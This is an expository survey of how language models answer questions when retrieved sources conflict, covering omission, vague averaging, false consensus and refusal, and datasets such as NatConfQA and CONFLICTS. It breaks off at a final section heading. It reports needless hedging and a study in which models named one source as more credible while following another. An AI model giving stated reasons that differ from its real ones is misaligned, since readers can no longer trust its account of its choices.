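# How language models fail on questions with conflicting reference answers: omission, vague averaging, false consensus and refusal

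## Questions with conflicting reference answers and the origin of the four categories

Large language models answer many factual questions by drawing on several documents, which sometimes contain answers that cannot all be true. Sometimes the conflict comes from one careless source. When reliable sources still disagree, a good response includes the competing answers and makes clear that they conflict. Models often fail to do this, and their errors are mostly of four kinds: omission, vague averaging, false consensus and refusal.

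The question of how much global temperature has risen can illustrate all of them. In NatConfQA, a dataset that Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Consensus or Conflict?*, the question has two answers on file, 0.45 °C and 0.8 °C. A good response might read: "One source puts the rise at 0.45 °C, but another puts it at 0.8 °C." The "but" matters, since without it a reader cannot know that the two numbers are rivals. The failing responses look like this:

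- An omission gives one answer and drops the other, for instance "Global temperature has risen by 0.8 °C."
- Vague averaging merges the values into a mean, a range or a general statement. The example in *Consensus or Conflict?* is "Temperatures have increased between 0.45 to 0.8."
- False consensus gives both values as if they were compatible, sometimes with an invented explanation. Here the published example is "Until 1945, the rise was 0.45 °C, and then 0.8 °C", which turns two rival estimates into two stages of one history.
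- A refusal gives no answer, or something beside the point, such as "Global temperature is an important measure of the climate."

### Passages, reference answers and conflicting pairs

Most research on these errors concerns retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search step finds passages related to the user's question and adds them to the model's input, and the model writes its answer from them. ChatGPT works this way when it searches the web. Yuan, Kong and colleagues point out in *Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References* that someone with a page of search results compares the sources by hand, whereas an assistant typically leaves the model to compare all the retrieved text. If the model then omits a conflicting source, the user may never learn that it existed.

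To test a model on such material, researchers need to know beforehand which answers the passages contain. Annotators therefore read the evidence and write the answers down, and these become the reference answers against which a response is checked. In the notation of Nachshoni and colleagues, each question *q* comes with a set of passages *P* = {*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ}, a set of reference answers *A* = {*a*₁, …, *a*ₘ}, and a set *C* of conflicting pairs:

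*C* = { {*aᵢ*, *aⱼ*} | *aᵢ* and *aⱼ* conflict }

The model receives *q* and *P* and writes a free-text response *y*. An ideal *y* contains every answer in *A* and marks exactly the pairs in *C* as conflicting.

The notation records conflicts between pairs of answers because an answer can conflict with some of the others and be compatible with the rest. A question about how much the sea will rise in the coming decades has three reference answers: several metres in 50, 100 or 200 years; 59 centimetres this century; and between 30 and 130 centimetres by 2100. The first conflicts with both of the others, but the second falls within the range of the third, so *C* contains two of the three possible pairs. When all the answers to a question are complementary, *C* is empty and a plain list is the right response. For example, dogs, cats and ferrets are all correct answers to a question about which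 pets can test positive for the virus that causes COVID-19.

A reference answer records what a source states, even if the source is wrong. The figure of 0.45 °C is probably an example. Nachshoni and colleagues do not trace it, but they took their climate questions from a fact-checking dataset. A copy of that dataset's text, *climate fever plus*, includes a sentence about Patrick Michaels, a climatologist who said on Fox News in 2018 that greenhouse gases might have caused half of 0.9 degrees of warming, which works out to 0.45. Science Feedback (2019), a fact-checking organisation, rated the claim misleading in *On Fox News Patrick Michaels falsely claims humans are only responsible for half of global warming*, because human activity accounts for roughly all of the warming since 1950 and most of it since 1900.

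If that is where the number comes from, the two answers may not conflict at all. *Consensus or Conflict?* gives the pair under three different questions: how much global temperature has risen, how much it has risen since 1900, and how large a change greenhouse gases have caused. An estimate of the greenhouse share conflicts with 0.8 °C only under the question about greenhouse gases. Under the other two, it would answer a different question. The example illustrates a conflict only if both numbers estimate the same quantity, and much of what follows depends on annotators having judged such cases correctly.

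### How often sources conflict

The usual estimate of how common such conflicts are comes from *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a dataset called QACC. The researchers took 1,510 questions that an earlier dataset had labelled unambiguous, retrieved up to ten Google results for each, and had crowd workers judge what answer each result supported when read on its own. A question counted as having conflicting contexts if two results led to different answers. About 25% of the questions had conflicts, 10% had at least three distinct answers, and 3% had four or more. Conflicts occurred in almost 40% of questions beginning with "how" and about 20% of those beginning with "who".

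The 25% can reasonably be read as an upper limit on strict conflicts. Liu and colleagues chose a definition looser than logical contradiction, in which two answers need only differ. In one of their examples, Google returned 2011, 2003 and the end of the 2010s as the release date of Kendrick Lamar's first album, and some of that spread may reflect what people count as an album. Each question also had a single annotator. When one of the researchers rechecked 50 questions, agreement on whether a conflict existed had a Cohen's kappa of 0.615, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is respectable, but a fair number of cases could still have been misjudged. The researchers also assumed that every question had one correct answer, so many of the conflicts are presumably between a right answer and a wrong one, rather than between two well-sourced answers that a careful reader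 could not choose between.

However, QACC excluded ambiguous and subjective questions, which are the most likely to have conflicting answers. The survey *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) lists ambiguity as a main source of factual conflict and cites research that found more than half of natural open-domain questions to be ambiguous. Conflicts also arise outside datasets. In September 2025, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues asked Perplexity, a commercial search assistant, "Should we all get vaccinated?" (*ConflictScore*, 2026). It retrieved several reliable documents with differing positions, some of which covered exceptions such as severe allergies, and recommended that everyone get vaccinated.

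### How NatConfQA came about

A random collection of documents contains few genuine conflicts, and finding them by hand takes a lot of work. Other researchers had used a language model to write false statements into otherwise reliable texts, which makes conflicts plentiful but artificial. Nachshoni and colleagues instead used fact-checking datasets, where people had already matched claims with evidence. Each entry contains a claim, a piece of evidence, and a label for whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is neutral. If a claim has both supporting and refuting evidence, its sources probably conflict.

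Nachshoni and colleagues used two datasets. Diggelmann, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2020) built CLIMATE-FEVER from 1,535 climate claims they found on the internet, each paired with five sentences from Wikipedia. They labelled 153 of the claims "disputed" because annotators found evidence on both sides. HEALTHVER, which Sarrouti, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2021) described in *Evidence-based Fact-Checking of Health-related Claims*, contains 14,330 pairs of health claims and evidence, with the evidence taken from abstracts of research on COVID-19 and related viruses. Many HEALTHVER claims repeat one another, so Nachshoni and colleagues kept only one conflicting claim for each of 55 topics. They ended up with 188 claims across both datasets, each with at least one supporting and one refuting piece of evidence.

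Two annotators split these claims between them. For each claim, they confirmed that the evidence conflicted, then wrote an open question (such as one beginning with "what" or "how much"). They listed the answers found in the evidence, linked each answer to its evidence and labelled each pair of answers as conflicting or not. Where possible, they added a yes/no question on the same point. The annotation tool displayed suggestions from a language model, which the annotators could edit or ignore. The annotators repeated most of these steps for claims without refuting evidence, to create a control set. Finally, the researchers replaced each evidence sentence with the paragraph or abstract containing it, because a search step returns passages rather than isolated sentences.

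The resulting dataset has 269 conflicting instances, 89 with open questions and 180 with yes/no questions, and 408 non-conflicting ones. Conflicting instances have an average of 5.6 passages of about 250 words each. A third person reviewed 40 instances and judged that 93% of the answers were supported by their evidence and that 92% of the conflicting pairs really did conflict.

Those rates are good, though 40 instances is a small check, and the remaining 8% of pairs still matter. If two compatible answers are labelled "conflicting", a response that lists both without mentioning a conflict is correct, but an annotator working from the labels will mark it as an error. One of the printed examples seems to have this problem. For the yearly ice loss from Greenland, the reference answers are "between 200 and 300" gigatonnes and "approximately 220" gigatonnes, and 220 lies within the range, much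 as 59 centimetres does in the sea-level example. The underlying judgments are also difficult. In CLIMATE-FEVER, agreement on whether a sentence supported or refuted a claim reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.334, where 1 is perfect agreement. Reconfirming each contradiction will have removed some of that noise, but the two annotators worked on separate halves of the conflicting claims, so their agreement with each other can't be measured.

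### The error analysis

Nachshoni and colleagues chose the four categories after a preliminary look at frequent errors, drawing partly on ECon, an earlier dataset of conflicting evidence. They then sampled 160 responses to the conflicting instances, 40 each from OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. Each model's responses were split evenly between yes/no and open questions. A graduate student compared each response with the reference answers. A response counted as free of error if it presented both sides with a clear contrast. Otherwise, it was assigned the one category that fitted best. Of the 160 responses, 80 contained an error.

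| Category | Name in *Consensus or Conflict?* | Reported share | Responses, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Choose Answer | 42% | 34 |
| Vague averaging | Answer Generalization | 17% | 14 |
| False consensus | Conflict Resolution | 13% | 10 or 11 |
| Refusal | Refrain from answering | 5% | 4 |
| Not accounted for | none | about 23% | 17 or 18 |

The last column is a reconstruction, because the paper gives only percentages and does not state outright what they are percentages of. The four shares add up to 77%. If they were shares of all 160 responses, there would be about 123 errors, but there were only 80. They must therefore be shares of the errors, which fits the accompanying text about what models did "when" they made mistakes. Since half of the responses were errors, the rates among all responses are half as high, about 21% for omissions and between 2% and 3% for refusals.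 The published version of November 2025 has the same figures as the preprint.

That leaves about 23% of the errors outside the four categories. The annotator's instructions included a code for errors that fitted no category, to be used with a note describing the problem. These errors most likely received that code, but Nachshoni and colleagues do not report how often it was used or what the notes contained. Some of the errors may be partial answers, though this is a guess. The definition of omission covers a response with only one of the reference answers, and some questions have three or more, so a response that gave two of four would fit none of the definitions well. Omission would remain the most common of the four categories however these 17 or 18 responses were classified, because even if all of them were vague averaging, that category would reach at most 32, compared with 34 for omission.

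The order of the smaller categories is much less certain. There were fourteen cases of vague averaging and ten or eleven of false consensus, and another sample could easily reverse that order. Treating the 80 errors as a simple random sample gives a 95% interval of roughly 32% to 53% for omission and 2% to 12% for refusal. These intervals leave out uncertainty in the annotator's judgment, since nobody labelled the responses a second time. The mix of questions will also have affected the counts. Yes/no questions have no numbers to average, so a sample with more of them might well contain less vague averaging. NatConfQA itself has a larger share, with yes/no questions making up two thirds of its conflicting instances. Nachshoni and colleagues do not break the errors down by type of question. They report that all four models had similar distributions, which is some evidence that no single model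 produced the pattern. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

### What the wording of the prompt does to the counts

All 160 responses came from Nachshoni and colleagues' default prompt, which doesn't mention conflicts. (Their conflict-aware prompt adds an instruction to indicate which answers conflict.) The default prompt does include an instruction to write a "concise, single-sentence answer" that "includes every distinct answer" found in the passages, so it is more than the bare question an ordinary user might type. That instruction can affect each of the four counts, though not always in the same direction.

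The omission result is more striking because the models were explicitly asked for all the answers, and about one response in five still contained only one. A model that gives one figure in reply to a plain question may just be brief, and many users would not mind. Most users never ask for all the answers, so omission is probably more common in everyday use than the error analysis suggests.

The default prompt's limit on length may have produced some of the vague averaging, since a range is the shortest way to fit two numbers into one sentence. The limit does not excuse the error, because "0.45 °C according to one source, but 0.8 °C according to another" is also a single sentence, though this would be harder to do with ten reference answers. False consensus is a more difficult case, because a response that reads "0.45 °C and 0.8 °C" follows the default prompt exactly. It gives every distinct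 answer in one concise sentence, and the prompt did not call for a remark about how the answers relate. Counting it as an error is fair from the reader's point of view, but the prompt is partly at fault. The prompt also presupposes answers and demands all of them, which leaves little room to decline, so the 5% figure for refusals may understate how often models avoid a contested question when they have more freedom.

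*Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tested the opposite instruction. The researchers hid conflicting statements in long texts and told the models to answer with only a person's full name, which left no room to mention a conflict. In texts of about 1,000 words, nearly every response gave only one of the conflicting names. When the researchers removed the restriction in some settings, models reported more of the conflicts but still left a large majority unmentioned. A narrow prompt therefore increases omissions but is not their main cause.

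## When an answer should report a disagreement

Giving one answer and dropping the rest is an error only if the reader needed the rest. Suppose someone asks how many countries have recognised same-sex marriage, and the search results give 35, 37 and 38. The number has grown over the years, so the lower figures probably come from older pages, and the reader wants the current count. Answering "38" omits two of the figures, but it is better than presenting the three counts as a dispute. A range can also be a fair summary of figures that never conflicted, and a plain list is right when every item on it is true. Refusal is different, because an irrelevant reply to an answerable question fails the reader whatever the sources contain. Evaluators therefore have to decide which questions call for a reported conflict before they count errors.

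### Five reasons why search results differ

The same-sex marriage question comes from CONFLICTS, a dataset that Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*. They sorted questions by why the search results differ and described how a person would typically respond to each type.

| Type | Example question | What the sources contain | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
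| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | "10th April 1912" and "April 1912" | A direct answer, with no alternatives or expressions of doubt |
| Complementary information | Is public transportation faster than driving in cities? | Bus lanes can make the bus faster; driving gets Americans to work twice as fast | The answers combined, but not framed as a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Is fasting beneficial for individuals with diabetes? | Small studies found weight loss and lower insulin needs; another source advises diabetics against it | A neutral summary of each side that makes the debate explicit |
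| Outdated information | How many countries have recognized same-sex marriage? | 35, 37 and 38 | The latest figure, with older ones optional |
| Misinformation | When did season 5 of Prison Break come out? | 4 April 2017 and 30 May 2017 | The correct date, ignoring the inaccurate source |

An answer needs to report a disagreement only when the conflict is between opinions or research outcomes. This category also includes historical questions on which there is no consensus. When the conflict comes from outdated information or misinformation, a model that gives only the correct answer has omitted nothing the reader needs.

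When sources give complementary information, a response should include the different answers but doesn't need to contrast them. Cattan and colleagues marked down a response to "Who has the biggest airport?" that named only King Fahd International Airport in Saudi Arabia, which is the largest by area. Atlanta's airport has the most passengers. The response is incomplete, but there is no disagreement for it to report.

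False consensus can be an error even when a single answer would have been enough. One rejected response to the *Prison Break* question gave 4 April as the premiere and added that the season "was released" on 30 May. Another search result shows that the season ended on 30 May, so the response presented one source's mistake as a second event.

It is less clear how much a response should say about an answer it rejects. Cattan and colleagues accepted a response that put the number of visitors to the International Space Station at 279 as of March 2024 and then gave two older figures with their dates. The older figures add a sentence, but they help a reader understand why other pages have lower numbers. When the conflict comes from misinformation, however, Cattan and colleagues expect the model to ignore the inaccurate source.

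In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) argue for more disclosure when a user unknowingly gives a model a document containing an error. To limit the harm, they think a model that carries out the task should also flag the false or contested claim, correct it, and make clear which statements come from the document and which from the model. They expect a careful model to flag more when the stakes are higher, for example in an official leaflet rather than a personal blog.

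The two positions are compatible if the difference depends on whether the user has already seen the faulty source. Someone who supplied a faulty document will probably keep using it, so it could still mislead them if a correct answer doesn't mention the fault. A warning is less useful to someone who asked a search assistant a question, because they may never have seen the bad page.

### How often a model responded as expected

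CONFLICTS contains 458 queries from five existing datasets, with an average of 9.2 search results each. Two annotators with linguistic expertise labelled each query independently and then settled their differences, and a third expert reviewed the result. They found no conflict in 161 queries, complementary information in 115, conflicting opinions or research outcomes in 115, outdated information in 62 and misinformation in 5. Only the queries with conflicting opinions or research outcomes, a quarter of the total, needed an answer that reported a disagreement, even though the researchers had picked datasets known to produce conflicts. The mix in ordinary searches could be quite different.

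Cattan and colleagues then had several models answer the queries, and used a model judge to decide whether each response showed the expected behaviour. The judge matched human ratings on 89% of a sample of 100. The best model was Gemini 2.5 Flash with "thinking", a mode in which it reasons before it answers. These are its percentages of responses with the expected behaviour:

| Type | Plain prompt | Model predicts the type first | Prompt states the correct type |
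|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4 | 74.7 | 90.1 |
| Complementary information | 83.3 | 83.3 | 94.7 |
| Outdated information and misinformation | 74.2 | 75.8 | 80.3 |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | 36.2 | 73.3 | 87.9 |

With the plain prompt, the model did reasonably well on everything except the queries where it had to report a disagreement. When the prompt stated the type, its score on those queries rose from 36.2% to 87.9%. The model could evidently write a balanced summary, but it often didn't when the prompt left out the type.

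The researchers also read 40 of this model's failures. When opinions conflicted, it gave only one viewpoint, or gave several while strongly favouring one. When the sources gave complementary information, it usually gave only one of the correct answers. But when the sources agreed, or differed only because some were out of date, it often hedged needlessly by expressing uncertainty or listing several possible answers.

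Cattan and colleagues do not say how many of the 40 were cases of needless hedging. The table implies about 145 failures, of which roughly 52 were on queries with one right answer (those labelled no conflict, outdated information or misinformation). That is more than a third, so needless hedging could account for a substantial share of the failures. Needless hedging also makes justified hedges less useful, because a reader learns nothing from "sources differ" if a model writes it about the Titanic's departure as well as about fasting and diabetes.

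Having the model predict the conflict type seems to make this problem slightly worse. On the 161 queries without a conflict, its score fell from 78.4% to 74.7% when it predicted the type first, and to 71.0% when it predicted the type and wrote the answer in one step. Those drops amount to about 6 and 12 queries, so each is weak evidence on its own, but both are in the expected direction.

The figure of 36.2% depends heavily on the judge. In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (October 2026), Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues put the same plain prompt to Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking, using 406 of the 458 queries. Their judge found the expected behaviour in 82.4% of responses on conflicting opinions, and in 97.1% when the prompt stated the correct type. The model did worse on outdated information, at 72.7%. Turning off thinking can't explain the gap, because the same model without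 thinking scored 65.7% across all types in the original experiment and 87.9% in the rerun.

Khatri and colleagues attribute the higher scores to a more generous judge, though Google may also have changed the model in the meantime. Their judge agreed with human annotators on 92% of 100 responses, about as well as the original judge had. The two groups of annotators may have applied different standards, for instance on how much a summary can favour one side and still be neutral. Stating the type helped with conflicting opinions in both experiments, so that finding is more secure than any one percentage. In the rerun, however, the prompt also described the expected behaviour, and part of the gain will have come from the model following that instruction.

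### A test for a real conflict

All of this assumes that an annotator can tell whether two answers exclude each other. Cattan and colleagues had their annotators ask whether the same person could plausibly agree with all the views in the sources. That question is useful only if the answers are about the same thing. *PropSegmEnt* (2022) introduced a collection of text pairs labelled for whether one supports or contradicts the other. In one example, "lonely road" contradicts "a crowd of people" only if both describe the same road at the same time.

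Other definitions build in the same requirement. *TVIR* (2026), which concerns systems that write research reports, counts two values for one quantity as a contradiction only if the report gives no explanation for the difference, such as a different subsample or date. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, count a conflict only when two documents give incompatible accounts of the same attribute of the same subject. Together these suggest a test with two steps:

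1. Do both answers describe the same quantity or event, for the same period and place, under the same definition?
2. If so, could one person accept both?

Two answers conflict only if the first reply is yes and the second is no.

NatConfQA's two answers on Greenland's ice loss fail at the second step, because 220 gigatonnes a year lies between 200 and 300. They differ in precision, as "10th April 1912" and "April 1912" do, and under the rules of CONFLICTS a response could just say "about 220 gigatonnes". An annotator working from NatConfQA's list would probably record that response as an omission, and might record "between 200 and 300" as vague averaging even though the range comes directly from a source.

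The conditions attached to a figure can also remove a conflict. Another NatConfQA question is about how much water vapour contributes to the greenhouse effect, and its answers are 36% to 66% under clear skies and 66% to 85% with clouds included. Nachshoni and colleagues correctly label these as compatible, but the two ranges would seem to conflict if a response left out the sky conditions. The question about Antarctica's rate of ice loss is harder to judge. Its reference answers are a gain of 82 gigatonnes a year and a loss of 220. These cannot both be true for the same years, but the answers are listed without dates, so the list alone cannot establish that they conflict.

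For the query "When did Toyota first come?", the short extracts that Google displays gave years that seemed to conflict, including 1933, 1937 and 1955. Cattan and colleagues read the full articles and found that the years referred to different things, such as separate divisions of the company and the release of its first cars. The right response gives each year with the event it belongs to. A single year would be incomplete, and saying that sources disagree about when Toyota began would be false. Because the extracts alone don't show what each year refers to, the researchers also gave the models longer passages from each page.

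Figures for different years are a similar case. Liu and colleagues, in their work on ConflictScore, use a question about the population of Cleveland, Wisconsin, for which a search may return numbers from different dates. These numbers are compatible when each is tied to its date. They conflict only if all are read as current, which is how CONFLICTS treats outdated information. An answer should give the latest number if the question is about the population today, and several if it is about how the village has changed.

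Some numerical disagreements do pass the test. The data released with *Blind Men and the Elephant* include a question about how many people died worldwide in the 1918 influenza pandemic, with the answers 50 million and 20 million. Both totals are for the same event, so they cannot both be right. The preferred answer begins by stating that historical accounts report conflicting totals. Another question asks for Mother Teresa's date of birth, which one source gives as 26 August 1910 and another as 27 August. This is also a conflict, though a small one, because a person has only one birth date.

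### Can software identify the type?

A search assistant cannot rely on annotators, so it would have to work out for itself why its sources differ. Khatri and colleagues mainly studied how well models do this, testing 11 "decision models", which choose among fixed options and return a probability for each instead of writing text. With the five types as options, these models were right on 50.0% to 67.0% of queries. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a newer general model, had the best result at 70.0%, compared with 61.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. All of them did better than labelling every query "no conflict", which would have scored 35%.

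Removing every publication date from the search results did not significantly change any model's accuracy. Khatri and colleagues suggest that the models recognise outdated pages from phrases such as "former" or "as of". If so, they could easily mistake an outdated page without such phrases for a current one.

Misinformation was even harder to identify. Only four of the test queries contained it naturally, so the researchers took 96 queries on which the sources agreed and planted a wrong answer in one source for each. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 52.1% of these cases as misinformation, so a system that relied on this label to discard false sources would have missed nearly half of them. The model also wrongly applied the label to 3.1% of the unaltered versions.

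The researchers also tried splitting the task into yes/no questions, which lowered the accuracy of all 11 models. One of these questions, close to the second step of the test above, was whether all the different answers could be correct at the same time. One model, Jev 1.13, labelled 89 of the 102 queries with conflicting opinions as complementary, possibly because opposing sources often rely on compatible facts. An article that favours online learning for its flexibility and one that opposes it for the lack of personal contact can both be right about those points. To count as conflicting, the articles must reach incompatible conclusions about whether online learning is as effective as a classroom.

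It is not yet clear whether predicting the type improves the final answers. With one judge, responses written from types predicted by Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the expected behaviour 91.6% of the time, compared with 87.9% for the plain prompt. With a second judge, the plain prompt scored higher, at 91.1% compared with 89.7%, but the difference was not significant. Using the correct types improved the responses under both judges.

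A system that identifies the type of conflict also needs a policy for answering each type, and designers do not all choose the same one. *ConflictRAG* (2026) describes a system that gives priority to the newest source for conflicts over time, while noting how the answer has changed, and presents every viewpoint for conflicts of opinion. For contradictory factual claims, it ranks the sources by authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency, and selects the best. That is reasonable if one source is wrong, but for the deaths of 1918 it would tend to favour one estimate where the evidence supports reporting both. *ConflictRAG* acknowledges that the consistency score could also reward an incorrect majority, although that score had little effect on the system's accuracy.

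### Whether annotators can know the type

People may not always be able to identify the type either. To label a source as misinformation, an annotator has to know that it is wrong, and to label it as outdated, they have to know that the fact has changed and that the sources aren't just counting differently. For example, sources give two dates for Mother Teresa's birth. If one is a copying error, a response should give only the other, but if biographers have never settled the matter, it should give both. Pan and colleagues kept both dates because their checks require authoritative support for each answer, independent of the original documents. This support shows that the disagreement isn't just an error on one page, but it doesn't establish which date is correct.

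Labelling a disagreement as misinformation can also mean taking a side in it. The classification prompt for CONFLICTS, which Khatri and colleagues reused word for word, gives "What is the capital of Israel?" as an example of misinformation, with Jerusalem as the correct answer and Tel Aviv as the incorrect one. Israel's government sits in Jerusalem, but most countries do not recognise the city as Israel's capital, and many readers would want to know that. A model that followed the expected behaviour for misinformation would probably not mention the lack of recognition.

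Labels can also go out of date. Liu and colleagues examined 50 cases in which their conflict detector had disagreed with existing labels and attributed 28 to wrong or noisy labels, including some whose answers had become outdated.

The best reply is that the type only has to describe what the evidence in front of the model supports, not the truth about the world. *From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) makes this limit explicit and applies the same five types to a new benchmark of 736 examples. Its reviewers agreed on the type about 95% of the time while screening the benchmark (Cohen's kappa 0.92) and 83% of the time on the training data (0.77). This suggests that the types are clear enough to use, although the reviewers were members of the research group who may have shared assumptions that outsiders would not, and people can agree on a wrong label. Humans agreed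 less on whether a response showed the expected behaviour (kappa 0.67), and agreement between humans and the model judges was lower still (0.41).

Uncertainty about the type of conflict is less of a problem if the standard is what the evidence supports. A response can give one answer when the passages contain a reason to set the others aside, such as a later count or a correction. When they contain no such reason, it should report the conflict, even if an expert could have resolved it. Adjudication covers the cases in between, where one answer is better supported but the other is still credible. This policy will sometimes include a false claim, because inaccurate pages seldom contain evidence that they are wrong. It would also produce needless hedging if a model applied it to answers that had not passed the test for a real conflict.

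Datasets could make the policy easier to check. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that annotators record which source should prevail, and that the task specify when the evidence warrants a qualified answer. It also proposes varying the sources' dates and independence while keeping the candidate answers fixed. A model that weighs evidence should then change its answer when a source becomes more reliable, but not when the same claim is worded more persuasively.

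## Omission: giving one answer and dropping the others

A model that has read two estimates of the death toll of the 1918 influenza pandemic, 50 million and 20 million, commits an omission error if it writes only "About 50 million people died". Omission was the largest of the four categories in the error analysis by Nachshoni and colleagues, at 42%.

Three kinds of response can look like omissions:

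- In a silent choice, the model gives one answer and doesn't mention the other.
- In adjudication, the model prefers one answer but reports the other and gives a reason: "About 50 million, according to the more recent source, although an older one gives 20 million."
- In a choice from prior belief, the model gives the answer it learned in training and would have given without any documents.

Only adjudication looks different in the answer. A choice based on prior belief usually reads like any other silent choice, so researchers have to ask the model the same question without the documents to find out what it would have answered. Sometimes a model writes that it is relying on its own knowledge, which is a weak form of adjudication because the reader learns of the conflict but can't check the reason.

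In Nachshoni and colleagues' error analysis, a response that adjudicated between the two answers would normally have passed, because it contrasts them. Judging by their automatic scores, dropping answers seems to be a much bigger problem than inventing them. On questions with conflicts, eight models using the default prompt gave an average of 56% to 71% of the reference answers, and 92% to 98% of the answers they gave appeared in the passages. The models scored 63 to 77 on a measure that combines the two. Four models scored above 90 on questions without conflicts, though some of that gap may exist only because those questions have fewer answers to find.

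### Explained and unexplained choices

Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *ECON*, separated choices that a model explained from those it didn't. They took questions from two public datasets and had Llama 3 70B, an openly available model, invent alternative answers and write a piece of evidence for each. For "Who won Britain's Next Top Model 2016?", one text gave Chloe Keenan as the winner and another gave Samantha Fox. Automatic checks discarded any text that did not lead to its intended answer. Three people labelled 200 of the resulting pairs, and their majority verdict on whether the texts conflicted matched the automatic label 92% of the time.

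The researchers then gave 120 conflicting pairs to two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3 Haiku and the stronger Claude 3 Sonnet, and asked them to reason before answering. They sorted the responses by hand into five behaviours:

| Behaviour | What the response does | Cheng and colleagues' view |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain from answering | States that the evidence conflicts and suggests no answer | Relatively objective |
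| Integration | Combines both texts and suggests that both answers are acceptable | Relatively objective |
| Resolve by content reliability | States the conflict and prefers the text or source that seems more reliable | Risky |
| Resolve by internal knowledge | States the conflict and uses the model's own knowledge to choose | Risky |
| Resolve by chance | Chooses an answer without a reasonable explanation | Least desirable |

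"Resolve by chance" made up 38% of Haiku's responses and 24% of Sonnet's. The category is slightly broader than omission because it also covers responses that mention both answers and then pick one for no good reason. Explained choices were less common. Based on the published percentages, the two "risky" behaviours together made up about 15% of Haiku's responses and 17% of Sonnet's.

To find out whether prior belief affected these choices, Cheng and colleagues also asked the models each question without the evidence. They counted a model as having a prior belief if its answer matched either of the two in the texts. Unexplained choices were more frequent when the model had a prior belief, rising from 34.9% to 45.7% for Haiku and from 20.8% to 28.3% for Sonnet. Both models also cited their own knowledge more often in these cases.

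This makes sense, since a model that already has an answer may treat text that agrees with it as conclusive. But judging from the percentages, the model had a belief in only 35 Haiku responses and 46 Sonnet responses, so each increase amounts to three or four extra unexplained choices. Neither increase would be statistically significant on its own. The questions a model can answer from memory may also differ in other ways, such as being about better-known subjects. Both models date from 2024, so the experiment's categories are now more useful than its rates.

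### Is adjudication an error?

Cheng and colleagues consider it risky for a model to choose an answer and explain the choice, because its preference depends partly on what it learned in training, which may be biased. They would rather leave the decision to the user. Nachshoni and colleagues similarly hope for systems that "embrace the complexity of conflicts rather than simply resolving them." Another objection is that nobody has a ranking of sources that works everywhere. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, regard trust in institutions as generally good, but note that lobbyists can capture institutions and that a marginalised person's account may sometimes be more credible than the official one.

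The argument for deciding between conflicting answers is that many questions have a "verifiable factual answer", a phrase from the CONFLICTS definitions reprinted by Khatri and colleagues. Some questions in *ECON* do. For example, Chloe Keenan won *Britain's Next Top Model* in 2016, and a language model made up the evidence that Samantha Fox did. A response suggesting that both names are acceptable may be neutral, but it is less useful than one that names Keenan and explains why.

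Some evidence also suggests that models choose better answers when told about a conflict. In their work on ConflictScore, Liu and colleagues had models use search results to answer multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. They then pointed out where the results conflicted and asked the models to answer again. Among questions with a detected conflict, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite corrected 74% of its 50 wrong answers and changed about 3% of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. GPT-4.1 mini improved less, correcting 37% of its 43 wrong answers.

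One of the spoiled answers came from a model asked whether it is illegal to chew gum in Singapore. It first answered correctly that only importing and selling gum are illegal. After learning of the conflict, it switched to "yes" because several authoritative-looking documents said that chewing was illegal too.

The model could have met most of this objection by writing that sources disagree and that it was following the majority, because a reader could then have looked further. Choosing one answer is therefore not an error when the response also includes the competing answer and gives a reason for the choice that the reader can check against the evidence.

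However, a stated reason may not be the real one. Schuster and colleagues asked models directly which of two sources was more credible, and also measured which source had more influence on the models' answers. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model significantly favoured one source when asked and the other when answering. They didn't test written explanations, but the result suggests that a model could say it chose an answer because the source was reliable when the real reason was something else.

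### Which answer survives

Omission would do less harm if models reliably kept the best-supported answer. But several experiments from 2026 found that much of what affects which answer a model keeps has little to do with the quality of the evidence.

#### The source and repetition

Schuster and colleagues used invented people, organisations and products so that the models could have no prior beliefs about them. Each prompt contained two tables that disagreed on a single detail, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to choose between the two values, A and B. The researchers measured the probability that the model assigned to A, first without naming any sources (context *C*) and then with a source attached to each table (context *C′*). The source preference is the change:

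SP = *P*(A | *C′*) − *P*(A | *C*)

A positive value means A's source helped A more than B's source helped B. Each pair appeared in both orders, so a bias toward picking the first table could not produce a preference by itself.

The researchers tested 13 openly available models on 7,440 pairs. Eleven favoured government agencies and newspapers over named individuals and social media accounts. The combined ranking put government first, then newspapers. All 13 models tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

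These preferences are sensible enough as rules of thumb, but repetition could overturn them. When two social media accounts each had a copy of the same table, and a government agency had a conflicting one, every model switched to the social media answer. The models were responding to the repeated text more than to the number of sources behind it. They stayed with the government when the prompt showed the table once and credited it to both accounts, but switched again when it showed the table twice and credited both copies to the same account. On the open web, where pages often copy one another, this could easily favour a widely copied mistake.

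A model forced to choose between A and B has to drop one, so the researchers repeated the test with a third option, "Can't be answered". That was a reasonable reply to two equally plausible claims with no sources, but nine of the 13 models gave it an average probability of 20% or less. The highest average was 59%, for Qwen2.5 32B. Naming the sources usually changed the third option's probability very little, and 11 models still followed the same ranking. The experiment measured probabilities rather than written answers and never let a model report both values, so it shows which answer a model is likely to keep, but not how often it would drop the other in ordinary use.

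#### The language of the source

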